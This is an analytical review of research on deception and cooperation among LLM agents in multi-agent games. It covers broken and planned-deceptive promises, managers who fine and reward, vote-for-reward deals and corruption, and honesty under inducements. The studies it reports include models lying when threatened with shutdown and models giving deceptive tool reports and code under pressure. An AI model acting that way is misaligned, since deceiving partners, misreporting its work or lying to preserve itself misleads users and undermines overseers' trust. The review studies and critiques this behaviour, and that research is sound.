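Shi and colleagues also asked GPT-5.1 to grade the reasoning behind 20,428 broken promises on a five-point scale. The reasoning scores 1 if it never mentions the announcement and 2 if it mentions the announcement but not the departure from it. It scores 3 if it acknowledges the change in neutral terms such as "reconsidering", and 4 if it uses words like "lie" or "break promise". It scores 5 if it is strategic, for example if it includes the point that nobody will see the choice.

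The paper reports that most of the models usually break promises without showing awareness of it, but its counts support a weaker claim. Low awareness scores (1 or 2) make up 54% of all graded cases, yet they are a majority for only four of the nine models: GPT-5 Nano, GPT-5 Mini, Qwen3-30B and DeepSeek V3.2. Qwen3-235B scored 4 or 5 on 40% of its broken promises, compared with about 2% for GPT-5 Nano.

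Silence is also weak evidence that a model failed to notice. The announcement was in the prompt, which asked only for brief reasoning, so a model may have seen the promise and considered it irrelevant. Filtering may also explain some of the silence, since some developers, including OpenAI, filter their models' reasoning before releasing it, and the two models that were silent most often are both OpenAI's.

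High scores can also mislead. In one case graded 5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote, "I publicly announced 0 to encourage others to catch more". But the experimenters had written the announcement, so the model supplied a deceptive motive after the fact for a choice it hadn't made.

### Whether an unnoticed broken promise is deception

*AI Deception* (Park, Goldstein and colleagues, 2023) defines deception by behaviour, calling a system deceptive when it systematically causes false beliefs in others as a way of promoting some outcome other than the truth. This definition is practical because someone who relies on a false announcement loses the same amount whatever the model intended, and nobody can yet read a model's intentions reliably. A test for stated intent would also clear GPT-5 Mini, which broke two thirds of its promises and rarely mentioned doing so. A later survey with the same main title,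 *AI Deception* (2025), also leaves out intention but requires that the false belief benefit the system, which would exclude promises broken to benefit others.

The traditional definition of lying requires an intention to deceive, although the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Definition of Lying and Deception* notes that no definition is universally accepted. Intention does not require a humanlike mind. *Ethical Implications of Training Deceptive AI* (2026) summarises a test by Ward and colleagues, under which an agent intends an outcome if it would have acted differently had that outcome been guaranteed anyway.

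Defining deception by intent is useful because it separates lies from mistakes and sensible changes of plan. An agent that promises to catch 2 fish, then learns that the others will take 8 and catches only 1 to save the lake, has broken its promise, but "deception" seems the wrong word for that. The remedy also depends on the cause. Shi argues that better training signals can reduce misleading outputs that arise as a side effect of training, whereas deliberate deception calls for limits on a system's objectives.

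The assigned promises don't clearly meet either definition. The other agents have already heard the announcement when the model acts, so its private choice can't be an attempt to make them believe it, though choosing the announcement could be. Nobody is misled either, because the other agents exist only as a line of text. The results show that some models' announcements would be nearly useless to a partner if someone else wrote them. "Broken promise" is an accurate term for this, while the study's own term, "lie", is too strong.

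### Promises that models make themselves

The case that models deceive is stronger when they write their own announcements, as they did in *When Agents Lie*, a follow-up by Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2026). Groups of five agents played the same six games for ten rounds. In each round, every agent wrote a private plan, made a public announcement, and then acted. The models were GPT-5.2, Llama 4 Maverick and Claude Opus 4.6.

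In the conditions with the most broken promises, more than 90% of them were planned, meaning the agent had already written in its private plan that it would announce one action and take another. This is much closer to intentional deception, although the prompt may have encouraged it by asking separately what the agent would do and what it would say. In the volunteer game, only 4.5% of GPT-5.2's broken promises were planned.

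How often each model broke its promises also depended heavily on the game. Claude Opus 4.6 broke none of its promises in the effort game and 61.9% of them in the volunteer game. Llama 4 Maverick's rate ranged from 10.2% in the fishing game to 98.6% in the bar game.

Honesty and cooperation did not always go together in the restaurant game. In single-model groups, GPT-5.2 broke 96.7% of its promises and Llama 4 Maverick 98.4%, but in opposite directions. The GPT-5.2 agents announced cheap dishes, ordered expensive ones and earned 2 points each. The Llama agents announced expensive dishes, ordered cheap ones and earned 2.99, almost the 3 points possible with full cooperation. When Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.2 played together, both at first announced cheap dishes and ordered expensive ones about 90% of the time. Within four rounds, they were announcing their expensive orders truthfully, so their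 broken-promise rate had fallen to zero even though they still weren't cooperating.

Llama's approach failed in mixed groups. A lone Llama agent that announced first among four Claude agents earned 0.02 points a round, while each Claude agent earned 2.62. Its behaviour suggests that it treated their announcements as commitments. Neither model's score in a single-model group would have predicted this result.

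A broken-promise rate also doesn't count deception by silence. In *What Game-Theoretic Benchmarks Miss*, Shi, Zhang and colleagues let GPT-5.4 agents send any messages they liked while gathering resources for a shared settlement. In 61–93% of the rounds with planned deception, depending on the agents' goals, the agents sent no deceptive message and only withheld what they knew.

### From three agents to ten

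In the original study, the average rate barely changed with group size, from 56.7% with three agents to 57.1% with five. Shi and colleagues then extended the three two-option games to groups of ten. The average stayed within about six percentage points in the volunteer game and about four in the restaurant game. In the bar game, it fell from 70.4% to 63.9%.

Shi and colleagues say that overall rates moved by less than 3.3 points when the number of agents rose from three to five, but their figures show larger changes for individual models. DeepSeek V3.2 rose by 7.7 points, while Qwen3-30B fell by 7.4 and Llama 3.3 70B by 5.8. In the two-option games, each model also faces only six scenarios with three agents and 20 with ten, so a single changed answer can move a rate by as much as 17 points.

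The rate of broken promises is stable across group sizes partly because of the experimental design. In a two-option game, a model that ignores its announcement breaks 50% of its promises whether the group has three members or ten. GPT-5 Mini's rate in the restaurant game was 50% at every size only because it kept ordering the expensive dish.

When a group grows from three agents to ten, the prompt mentions more agents and the payoffs shift a little, but still nobody can check the model's choice, fine it, or refuse to deal with it again. Any of these powers might make a promise worth keeping, so a model's profile could change completely under them even if it holds across group sizes. Testing this requires groups with such powers, like the ones with managers in which Seyedin and colleagues recorded agents lying about how much they would cooperate.

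## Six models with and without a manager

Seyedin and colleagues put one agent in charge of a group and let it fine and reward the others. Grok agents cooperated in 16% of their decisions when they had no manager and could not message one another, 95% when they could message but had no manager, and 100% when they had both. Most of the increase therefore came with messaging, although the summary's comparison of 16% with 100% suggests that enforcement caused it.

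### The Hierarchical Game

In August 2026, Seyedin and colleagues published a study of what they call the Hierarchical Game. It is the five-agent public goods game described earlier, played for 20 rounds with one agent as manager. The manager receives the same 20 tokens as the others, but only its prompt lists what each player contributed. After the contributions, the manager can spend up to 10 tokens on punishment and up to 10 on rewards. Each token spent on punishment takes three tokens from the target, and each token spent on rewards gives the target three. In the standard version, every agent then sees the fines, the rewards and the manager's written justification.

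The manager was permanent in some runs. In others, the role rotated every round, or the agents elected a manager every five rounds. In all three versions, each agent could send one public message to the group and one private message to a single agent before contributing.

The six models were GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Flash, DeepSeek V3, Grok 3 and Qwen Plus. Seyedin and colleagues ran them in June 2026 and call them frontier models, but newer ones existed by then. OpenAI had retired GPT-4o from ChatGPT in February, although developers could still use it in their own programs (OpenAI, 2026). In April, the Axios article *Anthropic releases Claude Opus 4.7, concedes it trails unreleased Mythos* (2026) compared Opus 4.7 with GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. Cooperation changed a lot between versions in Affonso's data, so "Claude" or "Grok" in the results below means only the version tested.

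The samples are also small. Seyedin and colleagues mention five trials per set-up in discussing the study's limits, but their appendix lists two to five, with only two for some of the most interesting comparisons. They report no variances and advise caution about differences of a few percentage points.

### What the manager can deter

A worker that keeps all 20 tokens instead of contributing them gains 20 × 0.68 = 13.6 tokens. Taking that gain away costs the manager 13.6/3, or about 4.5 tokens. The punishment budget is therefore enough to cancel the gains of two workers who contribute nothing, with about one token left over. If all four workers keep everything and the manager spreads its fines evenly, each worker loses 7.5 tokens and still keeps 6.1 tokens of the gain.

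Punishment can therefore protect cooperation more easily than it can start it. When three workers contribute and one doesn't, the manager can take up to 30 tokens from the free-rider, more than twice what that worker gained by free-riding. When nobody contributes, the manager can't fine all four workers enough to make free-riding unprofitable. It could get more from its budget by always fining the lowest contributor, since each worker would then want to give slightly more than someone else. It could also use rewards, which are enough to repay two workers for contributing everything. If it reliably rewarded two workers when they contributed and fined the other two when they didn't, all four would have a reason to contribute in full.

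The manager also pays one token for every three it fines a worker. This is worthwhile if the fine works, because a former free-rider that now contributes 20 tokens earns the manager 6.4 tokens in each later round. In a single-model group, however, the manager is another copy of the workers' model, so a tendency to free-ride may also affect whether the manager pays to punish anyone.

### Silent groups without a manager

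Without messages or a manager, Claude cooperated in 100% of its decisions, Grok in 16% and Qwen in none. Any contribution above zero counted as cooperation, so Claude scored 100% by giving 10 tokens, half of what it had.

Seyedin and colleagues also ran silent groups as the comparison for their speech experiment, and Grok cooperated only 4.5% of the time in them. For every model in these groups, the average contribution was close to 10 tokens times the cooperation rate: 9.95 tokens at 99.5% for GPT-4o, 9.7 at 97% for DeepSeek, and 5.6 at 55.5% for Gemini. The agents therefore seem to have mostly given either nothing or half their tokens, and the models differed in how often they gave half. If everyone gives 10 tokens, each agent earns 26 per round and gets half of the possible gain from cooperating.

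### What speech does without a manager

The speech experiment used single-model groups with no manager. The cooperation rates, in percent, were these:

| Model | No messages | Public only | Private only | Public and private |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| GPT-4o | 99.5 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| DeepSeek | 97 | 100 | 98 | 100 |
| Gemini | 55.5 | 99.5 | 31.5 | 93 |
| Grok | 4.5 | 95 | 77.5 | 95 |
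| Qwen | 0 | 55.5 | 15.5 | 62 |

The average contributions, out of 20 tokens, varied more:

| Model | No messages | Public only | Private only | Public and private |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude | 10.0 | 20.0 | 16.6 | 19.9 |
| GPT-4o | 9.95 | 12.4 | 10.0 | 10.0 |
| DeepSeek | 9.7 | 15.1 | 13.5 | 15.1 |
| Gemini | 5.6 | 15.0 | 3.3 | 18.5 |
| Grok | 0.4 | 19.0 | 12.2 | 19.0 |
| Qwen | 0.0 | 5.25 | 1.22 | 5.68 |

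The managed groups should be compared with the last column of each table, because the agents in both could send both kinds of message. With a manager, Grok cooperated 100% of the time, five points more than in groups that could talk but had no manager. That difference is equivalent to one round in 20 in which nobody gives anything. Qwen cooperated 56–76% of the time with a manager and 62% without one, so the manager's effect on Qwen is between a loss of six points and a gain of 14. The reported jumps from 16% to 100% for Grok and from 0% to as much as 76% for Qwen therefore come mostly from letting the agents talk.

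The effect on Qwen is less certain than this range suggests. In another experiment, Seyedin and colleagues also gave single-model groups an elected manager and both kinds of message, but added a sentence telling the agents whether the other players were human, AI or unknown. Qwen cooperated 88.5–96.5% of the time. Either the added sentence strongly affects Qwen's cooperation, or its behaviour varies widely between runs. It's hard to tell which with so few trials.

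Adding a manager didn't consistently raise contributions in single-model groups that could already talk. Claude, GPT-4o and DeepSeek cooperated 100% of the time in those groups, so a manager could only change how much they gave. When managing cost the manager three tokens a round, GPT-4o's average contribution rose from 10.0 tokens to 14.8 and Gemini's rose slightly, from 18.5 to 19.8, while Claude's fell from 19.9 to 16.4. The averages for DeepSeek (15.1 without a manager, 15.0 with one) and Grok (19.0 and 18.9) barely changed.

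Public messages also changed the relationship between how often models cooperated and how much they gave. Claude's contributions doubled, but its cooperation rate stayed the same. When Grok cooperated, it now gave everything, while Qwen still gave a little under half. Grok and Qwen looked alike in silent groups, but once both could talk, Grok gave more than three times as much.

Most of the gain in cooperation from messaging came from public messages. With only private messages, Gemini cooperated less than it did with no messages, and Qwen cooperated only 15.5% of the time. One likely reason is that a private message reaches a single agent, so the other three don't learn of any promise it contains. *Multi-Agent Strategic Games with LLMs* (2026) supports this explanation with newer models. It found that public communication reduced war among GPT-5, GPT-5 Mini and Claude Sonnet agents in a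 repeated game. The agents used public messages to agree on how to interpret the game, and they cited the peaceful rounds so far as proof that restraint was working. Of GPT-5's public messages, 29.2% proposed rules or procedures.

Communication didn't make Qwen reliable, however. With public messages only, 33.5% of Qwen's messages announced a contribution that differed from what it then gave. The figure was 20.3% with both kinds of message and 21.4% when an elected manager could also punish in full view of the group, so the power to fine Qwen agents did not reduce their broken promises. These rates depend partly on how Seyedin and colleagues interpreted vague statements. They used text patterns and GPT-4o to identify promises, and treated "I believe in cooperation" as a promise of about 17.5 tokens. An agent that wrote this and then gave 10 might count as deceptive even though it never promised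 a specific amount.

### What a silent manager might do

Seyedin and colleagues found that a manager adds little once agents can communicate. Grok had already reached 95% with communication, which left almost no room for a manager to improve on it. The study didn't include a manager in a group that couldn't talk, so punishment might still work well there.

A human experiment did include all the combinations. Bochet, Page and Putterman (2002), in *Communication and Punishment in Voluntary Contribution Experiments*, had groups of four students play ten rounds of a public goods game with 10 experimental dollars per round. Some groups couldn't communicate. Others could exchange only possible contribution figures, use an anonymous chat room before rounds one, four and seven, or meet for five minutes at the start. In half of the groups, members could also punish one another, paying 25 cents for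 each dollar they took away. The average contributions, out of 10, were these:

| Communication | Without punishment | With punishment |
|---|---|---|
| None | 4.75 | 6.93 |
| Figures only | 4.68 | 6.72 |
| Chat room | 8.14 | 9.59 |
| Face to face | 9.62 | 9.77 |

The headline figures for Grok compare silent groups without punishment to chat groups with it. The same comparison among people gives a rise of 4.84 in contributions. Chat alone accounts for 3.39 of that, and punishment adds 1.45 once people can chat. In groups that can't communicate, punishment raises contributions by 2.18, so its effect depends on whether people can chat. Punishment mattered most in the last round, when chat groups contributed 5.21 without it and 8.75 with it. An average over all 20 rounds could hide a similar effect in the groups of language models.

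Punishment didn't raise people's earnings. Silent groups earned 12.85 per round without it and 12.52 with it, because fines cost both the punisher and the target. Chat groups earned 14.88 without punishment and 14.93 with it.

In these experiments the members punished one another. O'Gorman, Henrich and Van Vugt (2009) found in *Constraining free riding in public goods games* that one designated punisher can also sustain cooperation among people. On human evidence alone, we could expect a silent manager to help.

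The closest evidence on language models suggests the opposite. In *LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games*, Teo (2026) tested Qwen 2.5 models of different sizes in the four-player game of Herrmann and colleagues. Adding punishment slightly lowered the models' final-round contributions but raised people's by about 12 tokens. Without punishment, the models' contributions had stayed flat or risen over the rounds while people's fell, so punishment had less of a decline to prevent in the models. Teo interprets this as a sign that the models don't update their expectations of the other players during a game. An agent that doesn't anticipate fines has no reason to change its behaviour because of them. The result is only weak evidence of how Grok or Qwen Plus would respond to a silent manager, because the models tested are older and mostly smaller than Qwen Plus, and any agent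 in the game could punish.

Better evidence that communication alone increases cooperation comes from *Cheap Talk Stabilizes Strategic Interaction in LLM Agents* (Lorè, Zhu and Heydari, 2026). The paper tested four small open-weight models in the prisoner's dilemma and three other two-player games. Its two conditions differed only in whether each player sent a one-sentence, non-binding message before each round. In all four games, messages added 26 to 30 percentage points to the share of rounds in which both players chose the option that means cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma.

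Persuasion may not explain all of that rise. Without messages, Qwen 2.5 7B changed its choice after every round in 91.5% of its games, even in a game where one option was always better. Averaged over all models and games, players changed their choice 63.8% of the time without messages and 18.9% with them. Some of the apparent growth in trust may come from models sticking to one option once they have written down a plan. If something similar happened to Grok and Qwen Plus, messages could have raised their contributions even if the two models gave little weight to what the other agents wrote.

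### Mixed groups

The manager had a larger effect when different models played together. Seyedin and colleagues formed six mixed groups, each leaving out one of the six models. With an elected manager and both kinds of message, every group cooperated 99–100% of the time. The researchers then ran the same groups with the same messages but no manager. Because the agents could talk in both cases, this comparison doesn't have the flaw in the Grok figures. The last column shows how many percentage points of cooperation each group lost without a manager.

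| Model left out | Cooperation without manager (%) | Contribution without manager (of 20) | Loss (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen | 99.5 | 18.2 | 0.5 |
| Gemini | 90.0 | 12.5 | 9.0 |
| DeepSeek | 86.5 | 12.9 | 12.5 |
| Grok | 85.5 | 17.1 | 13.5 |
| GPT-4o | 84.0 | 16.8 | 15.0 |
| Claude | 80.5 | 12.9 | 19.5 |

In a group of five, one agent that never contributes lowers the cooperation rate by 20 points, and the group without Claude lost almost that much. In every unmanaged group that included both Grok and Qwen, the two reduced their contributions towards zero by round 20. Grok's contributions fell only modestly when Qwen was absent.

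Seyedin and colleagues conclude that Qwen's presence creates the need for a manager, since the group without Qwen hardly changed with one. Their data suggest that the need also depends on Qwen's partners. When they put one Qwen agent with four Claude agents and no manager, the group cooperated 99.5% of the time and gave 19.5 tokens on average, and Qwen kept contributing almost everything until the end. In groups made up only of its own copies, Qwen gave nothing when they could not talk and less than a third of its tokens when they could. Qwen's single-model score would therefore have been a very poor guide to how the mixed group behaved.

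The cooperation rate is a poor guide to how well the unmanaged groups did. The group without Gemini cooperated more often than the group without GPT-4o (90% against 84%) but contributed less on average (12.5 tokens against 16.8). Each extra token of average contribution raises average earnings by 0.6 tokens, so the group without GPT-4o earned about 2.6 tokens more per agent per round.

Mixed groups give better evidence of a manager's effect than single-model groups, but they don't show that punishment caused that effect. Removing the elected manager also removed the campaign speeches, the public justifications, the rewards and the only agent that could see who had contributed what. Each figure for groups without a manager comes from just two games.

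Two smaller experiments suggest that managed groups cooperate well in many combinations of models. Groups of Grok and Qwen, with three agents of one model and two of the other, cooperated 88% of the time under an elected manager, although neither model gives much when agents can't communicate. When Seyedin and colleagues named each player's model in the prompts of the mixed groups, cooperation didn't change. But those groups already cooperated almost all the time, so the information could hardly have increased cooperation.

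### A manager from another model

When every member of a group is the same model, it is unclear whether good results come from the manager or the workers. Seyedin and colleagues therefore made one model the permanent manager of four workers running another model, in six pairings with two games each.

| Manager | Workers | Workers' cooperation (%) | Workers' contribution (of 20) |
|---|---|---|---|
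| Claude | Grok | 100 | 20.0 |
| Grok | Claude | 100 | 19.9 |
| Qwen | Claude | 100 | 10.0 |
| Grok | Qwen | 95.0 | 19.0 |
| Claude | Qwen | 92.5 | 18.4 |
| GPT-4o | Qwen | 91.2 | 13.4 |

The workers' model largely determined whether they cooperated. Claude and Grok workers always gave something, and Qwen workers did so 91–95% of the time under all three managers. The manager's model affected how much workers gave. Claude workers gave 19.9 tokens under a Grok manager but 10.0 under a Qwen manager, and Qwen workers gave about five tokens more under Claude or Grok than under GPT-4o.

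Claude agents that could talk gave 19.9 tokens with no manager, but only about half that with a Qwen manager, which is the level of silent Claude groups. Each agent would lose about six tokens a round from this drop. Seyedin and colleagues conclude that a weak manager can't break good workers, which is true of the cooperation rate but not of the amount Claude workers contributed.

It is unclear whether Qwen workers cooperate more often when another model manages them. They cooperated 91–95% of the time under other models and 56–76% under Qwen managers, but the rate was also 88.5–96.5% in the runs with the added sentence about the other players. Their contributions rose more clearly, from 5.7 tokens in Qwen groups that could talk but had no manager to 18.4 under Claude and 19.0 under Grok.

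Even that increase may not come from the power to punish. A Claude or Grok manager also contributes and sends messages as a member of the group, and the experiment had no comparison group of one Claude agent and four Qwen agents without a manager. The published table lists no punishments or rewards in any of the six pairings. If that is correct, the managers got their results through messages, example or the possibility of a fine. But it may be a recording error, because the table gives the Grok workers under Claude a group gain of 1,520 tokens over the game, while full contributions by all five agents can produce only 1,200. Rewards would be the most obvious source of the rest.

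A leader can help a group without being able to fine anyone. In *Evaluating Cooperation in LLM Social Groups through Elected Leadership*, Faulkner, Deshpande and colleagues (2026) had agents harvest a shared resource that ran out if they took too much. Elected leaders proposed a policy, saw what each agent had taken, reported to the group and opened the discussion, but they had no budget for fines or rewards. Groups with these leaders harvested 55.4% more in total and lasted 128.6% longer than groups without leaders. Groups without leaders could also discuss the harvest, so discussion alone doesn't explain the difference. However, the prompts gave leaders social attitudes ranging from altruistic to competitive, while ordinary members had neutral ones, so some of the benefit may have come from the leaders' extra instructions.

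Seyedin and colleagues describe two effective styles of management. Claude sent many messages, made deals and warned of punishment, whereas Grok said little and relied on fines. They also rank the models by how much the agents earned in single-model groups, from highest to lowest: Claude, Grok, Gemini, DeepSeek, GPT-4o and Qwen. They report the same order under every type of manager, but their figures show Gemini ahead of Grok when managers were elected or rotated. The earnings also depend on the workers and probably on how generously the manager hands out rewards, so they don't measure management skill alone.

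GPT-4o's low rank is more convincing because it also did worst of the three models that managed Qwen workers. Qwen workers gave 5.6 more tokens under Grok than under GPT-4o, even though GPT-4o had cooperated 99.5% of the time in silent groups, far more often than Grok. Seyedin and colleagues note that GPT-4o rarely used the manager's powers, which no one could have learned from its record as a contributor.

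## Pay, hidden punishment and elections

In the standard Hierarchical Game, the manager's job is unpaid and the manager pays for fines and rewards out of its own earnings, so a model that only maximizes its tokens has little direct reason to seek the job. Seyedin and colleagues also ran games in which the job paid a salary, and games in which most agents could not see the manager's punishments. These games used single-model groups with elected managers and both kinds of message.

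### A salary for the manager

The salary was 5 tokens a round on top of the usual 20, which added 25 tokens over a five-round term. A paid manager could spend its whole salary on rewards, giving its supporters 15 tokens a round, and still earn as much as an unpaid manager that spent nothing. The salary therefore made the job worth winning and gave candidates something to offer their supporters.

Seyedin and colleagues counted "deal offers", which they define as private messages that explicitly trade a vote for a reward. The figures are offers per 100 agent-rounds. An agent-round is one agent playing one round.

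| Model | Without salary | With salary |
|---|---|---|
| Claude | 20.0 | 23.8 |
| Qwen | 12.0 | 26.0 |
| Gemini | 0 | 7.2 |
| DeepSeek | 0 | 4.2 |
| Grok | 0 | 1.4 |
| GPT-4o | 0 | 0 |

When the job has no salary, Gemini, DeepSeek, Grok and GPT-4o all make no offers. A model might make none because it avoids trading favours, because the idea never comes up, or because the job isn't worth buying, and results from an unpaid job can't show which. If the job wasn't worth buying, a salary gives the model a reason to start making offers. Gemini did so once the job paid, but GPT-4o did not.

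It is less clear why GPT-4o made none. Seyedin and colleagues call its behaviour principled, but GPT-4o also rarely used the manager's powers, so it may not have been competing for the job. It did make about a dozen offers elsewhere in the study, an overall rate of 0.5 per 100 agent-rounds.

Some of the increases are small. The published rates are consistent with five games per condition, or 500 agent-rounds, so Gemini's rate of 7.2 corresponds to 36 messages and Grok's 1.4 to seven, which could all have come from one agent.

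The classification is also doubtful. Seyedin and colleagues sorted the messages with text patterns and GPT-4o Mini, without checking the categories against human judgement. In the four deal offers they print, only Claude asks for a vote. Qwen offers to contribute 10 tokens if the recipient does the same, and Gemini and GPT-4o make similar offers. These three offers seem to fit the study's separate coordination category better. If most of Gemini's 36 offers were like the printed one, the salary made Gemini agents talk more about contributions rather than buy votes.

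Seyedin and colleagues also conclude that it matters whether the job pays or costs, but not how much. They base this on two costs, 3 and 5 tokens a round, which led to similar contributions and numbers of private messages. They tested only one salary, so a larger one might produce more deals.

### Governance or corruption

In the printed offer, Claude asks the recipient to vote for it and promises to push for high contributions and reward agents that cooperate. A human politician could say the same in public. The reward depends on contributing, so the promise could help the group. Promising one voter tokens regardless of what that voter contributed would have been a bribe. It would also have harmed the other agents, because the reward budget is small and tokens spent on votes can't encourage contributions.

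The count of deal offers doesn't separate these cases. Seyedin and colleagues accept that outsiders would struggle to tell governance from corruption here, and they consider this a real feature of leadership. The reward records could partly settle the question by showing whether winners rewarded the agents that voted for them or those that contributed. Of the deals the researchers could trace from vote to reward, both sides kept only 18%, the voter broke 39% and the manager broke 33%. Seyedin and colleagues don't explain the remaining 10% or give the number of deals traced.

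*I Can't Believe It's Corrupt* (Vedanta S P and Kumaraguru, 2026) used a stricter measure. Its agents held government posts, such as the treasury or parliament, under three invented systems labelled communist, socialist and federal. The systems differed in how they divided power and oversight. A separate language model checked the transcripts for clear abuses of authority or exchanges of favours, and its labels agreed substantially with those of human readers on a sample of 200 segments. The table gives the percentage of runs with at least one such case.

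| Model | Socialist | Communist | Federal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0 | 10 | 60 |
| GPT-5 Mini | 30 | 75 | 42 |

GPT-5 Mini was more corrupt than Claude under two systems and less corrupt under the third, although each figure seems to come from only about ten runs. Vedanta S P and Kumaraguru conclude that the system matters more than the model, but they limit this to models that weren't corrupt in nearly every run. When their four small Qwen models are included, the average corruption rate varies from 23% to 100% between models but only from 57% to 74% between systems. The results support a narrower conclusion, that testing Claude and GPT-5 Mini under one system could not have shown how they rank under all three.

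### Hidden and anonymous punishment

In the standard game, the manager's fines and justifications are public. Seyedin and colleagues added a hidden condition, in which only the punished agent learns of the fine, and an anonymous condition, in which the punished agent sees that it lost tokens but not who took them or why. The table gives the percentage of promises agents broke.

| Model | Public punishment | Anonymous punishment |
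|---|---|---|
| Claude | 0 | 2.0 |
| GPT-4o | 0 | 2.4 |
| Grok | 0 | 4.3 |
| DeepSeek | 0 | 0 |
| Gemini | 4.2 | 7.3 |
| Qwen | 21.4 | 21.7 |

When punishment was hidden, Claude broke 0.6% of its promises, Grok 2.6% and Gemini 11.3%. Gemini was less honest with hidden punishment than with anonymous punishment, although anonymous punishment conceals more.

Seyedin and colleagues interpret this as a "watching eyes" effect, in which models stay honest because others can check on them. But in all three conditions the manager sees every contribution and the other workers see only the total, so the workers are watched equally closely. The new conditions hide only the manager's conduct, and only partly, because a worker that loses tokens can guess that the manager took them. A better explanation might be that public fines and justifications remind every agent of the rule and the penalty for breaking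 it.

The differences are also small in absolute terms. Five agents playing 20 rounds in each of five games can send at most 500 public messages per condition, so GPT-4o's 2.4% is at most 12 broken promises, Claude's 2.0% at most 10 and Grok's 4.3% at most 21. A difference of 12 broken promises against none would be unlikely to arise by chance if the messages were independent, but they aren't. One GPT-4o agent could account for all 12 by promising 15 tokens and giving 9 in twelve rounds of a single game.

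Results varied widely between the two sets of silent groups without a manager, although the set-ups were supposedly identical. Gemini cooperated 96% of the time in the first set and 55.5% in the second, while DeepSeek went from 64% to 97%. Broken promises may vary less than cooperation, but gaps this large make a shift of two to four points hard to trust. The comparison of public with anonymous punishment has the same weakness, since the public figures come from an earlier experiment.

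The results for individual models have two further problems. The appendix lists hidden and anonymous runs for only Claude, GPT-4o, Grok and Qwen, but the text also reports results for DeepSeek and Gemini, so no listed runs support DeepSeek's apparently unshakeable honesty. The rule for detecting broken promises is also crude. It flags any gap between what an agent promised and what it gave that exceeds 5 tokens or 25% of the promised amount. As described, it would count giving more than promised as a broken promise, even though Shi and colleagues showed that some broken promises help the group.

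*Social Catalysts, Not Moral Agents* (Hu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) provides better evidence on visibility, because it varied whether agents could see one another's contributions. Groups of ten agents, using GPT-4.1, Gemini 2.5 Flash or DeepSeek V3, played a public goods game for ten rounds without punishment. When agents saw only the group average, the share of their wealth they contributed fell by about three percentage points a round. Showing them each agent's contribution cancelled roughly all of that decline, about the same effect as adding one program that always gave everything. The experiment did not measure honesty.

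### Whether honesty is a fixed trait

Seyedin and colleagues conclude from the salary and punishment results that the models' honesty is closer to a "strategic equilibrium" than to a fixed trait. On this view, models are honest because the current rules make honesty worthwhile, and they may stop when the rules change. The salary result supports this only indirectly, since offering a deal isn't dishonest in itself, and the punishment result is based on a handful of messages.

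Studies with stronger inducements support the idea better. In *Lying to Win* (Marioriyad, Rohban and colleagues, 2026), a model secretly chose an object. The researchers copied the conversation several times and asked about a different object in each copy. A model that denied every object, including its own, had lied. GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Qwen3-235B all followed the rules in a neutral setting. When the prompt threatened them with shutdown, Qwen3-235B lied in 42% of cases, Gemini 2.5 Flash in 27% and GPT-4o in none. Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-4o also behaved similarly in the Hierarchical Game until the manager's job came with a salary.

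*DecepEval* (Xu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) tested nine newer models on 1,532 professional tasks, each in two versions that differed only in an added inducement, such as a deadline, a reward, weak checking or a conflicting demand. Every model deceived more with the inducement in all three kinds of task: reporting what a tool returned, writing code, and long assignments in which the facts changed partway through. In the long assignments, Grok 4.5 went from deceiving in 3.1% of tasks, the second-lowest rate, to 99.6%, the highest. GPT-5.6 Sol had the lowest rate in both versions, but its rate still rose from 1.5% to 47.8%.

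The rank correlation between the versions with and without an inducement, calculated from the published rates, is 0.63 for coding, 0.48 for tool reports and −0.10 for long assignments. The last figure partly reflects a ceiling effect, since five of the nine models deceived in more than 90% of the long assignments when given an inducement. Even so, the results without an inducement were a mediocre predictor of how honest a model would be when given one.

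Rewards produced more deception than threats. In the tool reports, an incentive produced the most deception in eight of the nine models, and pressure produced the least in seven. Adding inducements did not always increase deception. As Xu and colleagues added pressure, conflict and weak checking to an incentive, Claude Opus 5's deception rate fell from 58.7% to 19.3% and its refusals rose from 24.2% to 57.0%, perhaps because the manipulation became obvious. Some inducements were also close to orders. In one, a department required the agent to keep a report's original conclusion, so the agent might have written a false report out of obedience.

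These results show that honesty depends on the conditions, but they don't rule out stable traits. A person who lies only when paid to has a stable trait, but watching them work unpaid wouldn't reveal it. Qwen broke about 21% of its promises under both public and anonymous punishment, which looks more like a fixed tendency than a response to rules. "Equilibrium" is also too strong a word, because Seyedin and colleagues didn't test whether any agent could earn more by changing only its own behaviour. A more defensible claim is that an honesty score describes a model under the conditions of the test.

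### Elections that rarely change the manager

Every five rounds, the manager defended its record, the candidates gave speeches, and each agent cast one vote. The candidate with the most votes won, even without a majority, and a random draw settled ties. Seyedin and colleagues report that the manager changed in none of the 27 elections in single-model groups and in four of the 48 elections in mixed groups. In each of those four, either Claude replaced Grok or Grok replaced Claude.

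They attribute this to vote-splitting. A manager with two of the five votes stays in the job if three challengers get one each. This explains how a manager can stay without a majority, but not why the manager always gets the extra vote. If all five agents voted for themselves, a random tie-break would replace the manager four times out of five, so some agents must have favoured the current manager. That isn't surprising in a single-model group, where holding the job may be the only clear difference between one copy and another.

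Seyedin and colleagues also suggest that leadership changes only in mixed groups, and that diversity may therefore be a requirement for good governance. Four changes of manager are too few to support that. If both kinds of group changed managers equally often, all four changes would fall in the mixed groups about 16% of the time. There were also only 27 elections, although the design implies at least 36 (six models, at least two games each, and three chances per game to replace the first manager).

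Keeping a manager isn't necessarily a failure either, because the mixed groups with elected managers already cooperated almost all the time and voters had little to correct. Elections could help more in the shared-resource game of Faulkner and colleagues, where the candidates had different social attitudes. Groups with elected leaders harvested 16.7% more than groups with a fixed leader and lasted 35.5% longer. Voters usually chose candidates who favoured the group, and competitive candidates often received no votes.

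Elections helped mainly by avoiding bad leaders. In groups of eight GPT-4o agents told to be truthful, the average harvest was 179 units with elected leaders, 101 with a fixed competitive leader and 221 with a fixed prosocial one. The comparison with the prosocial leader is somewhat biased against elections, because losing candidates stayed in the group and the competitive ones kept taking large harvests. Still, a group that already knows which candidate is best may gain little from voting, and five copies of one model with the same instructions offer little choice of leader.

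### Good contributors as managers

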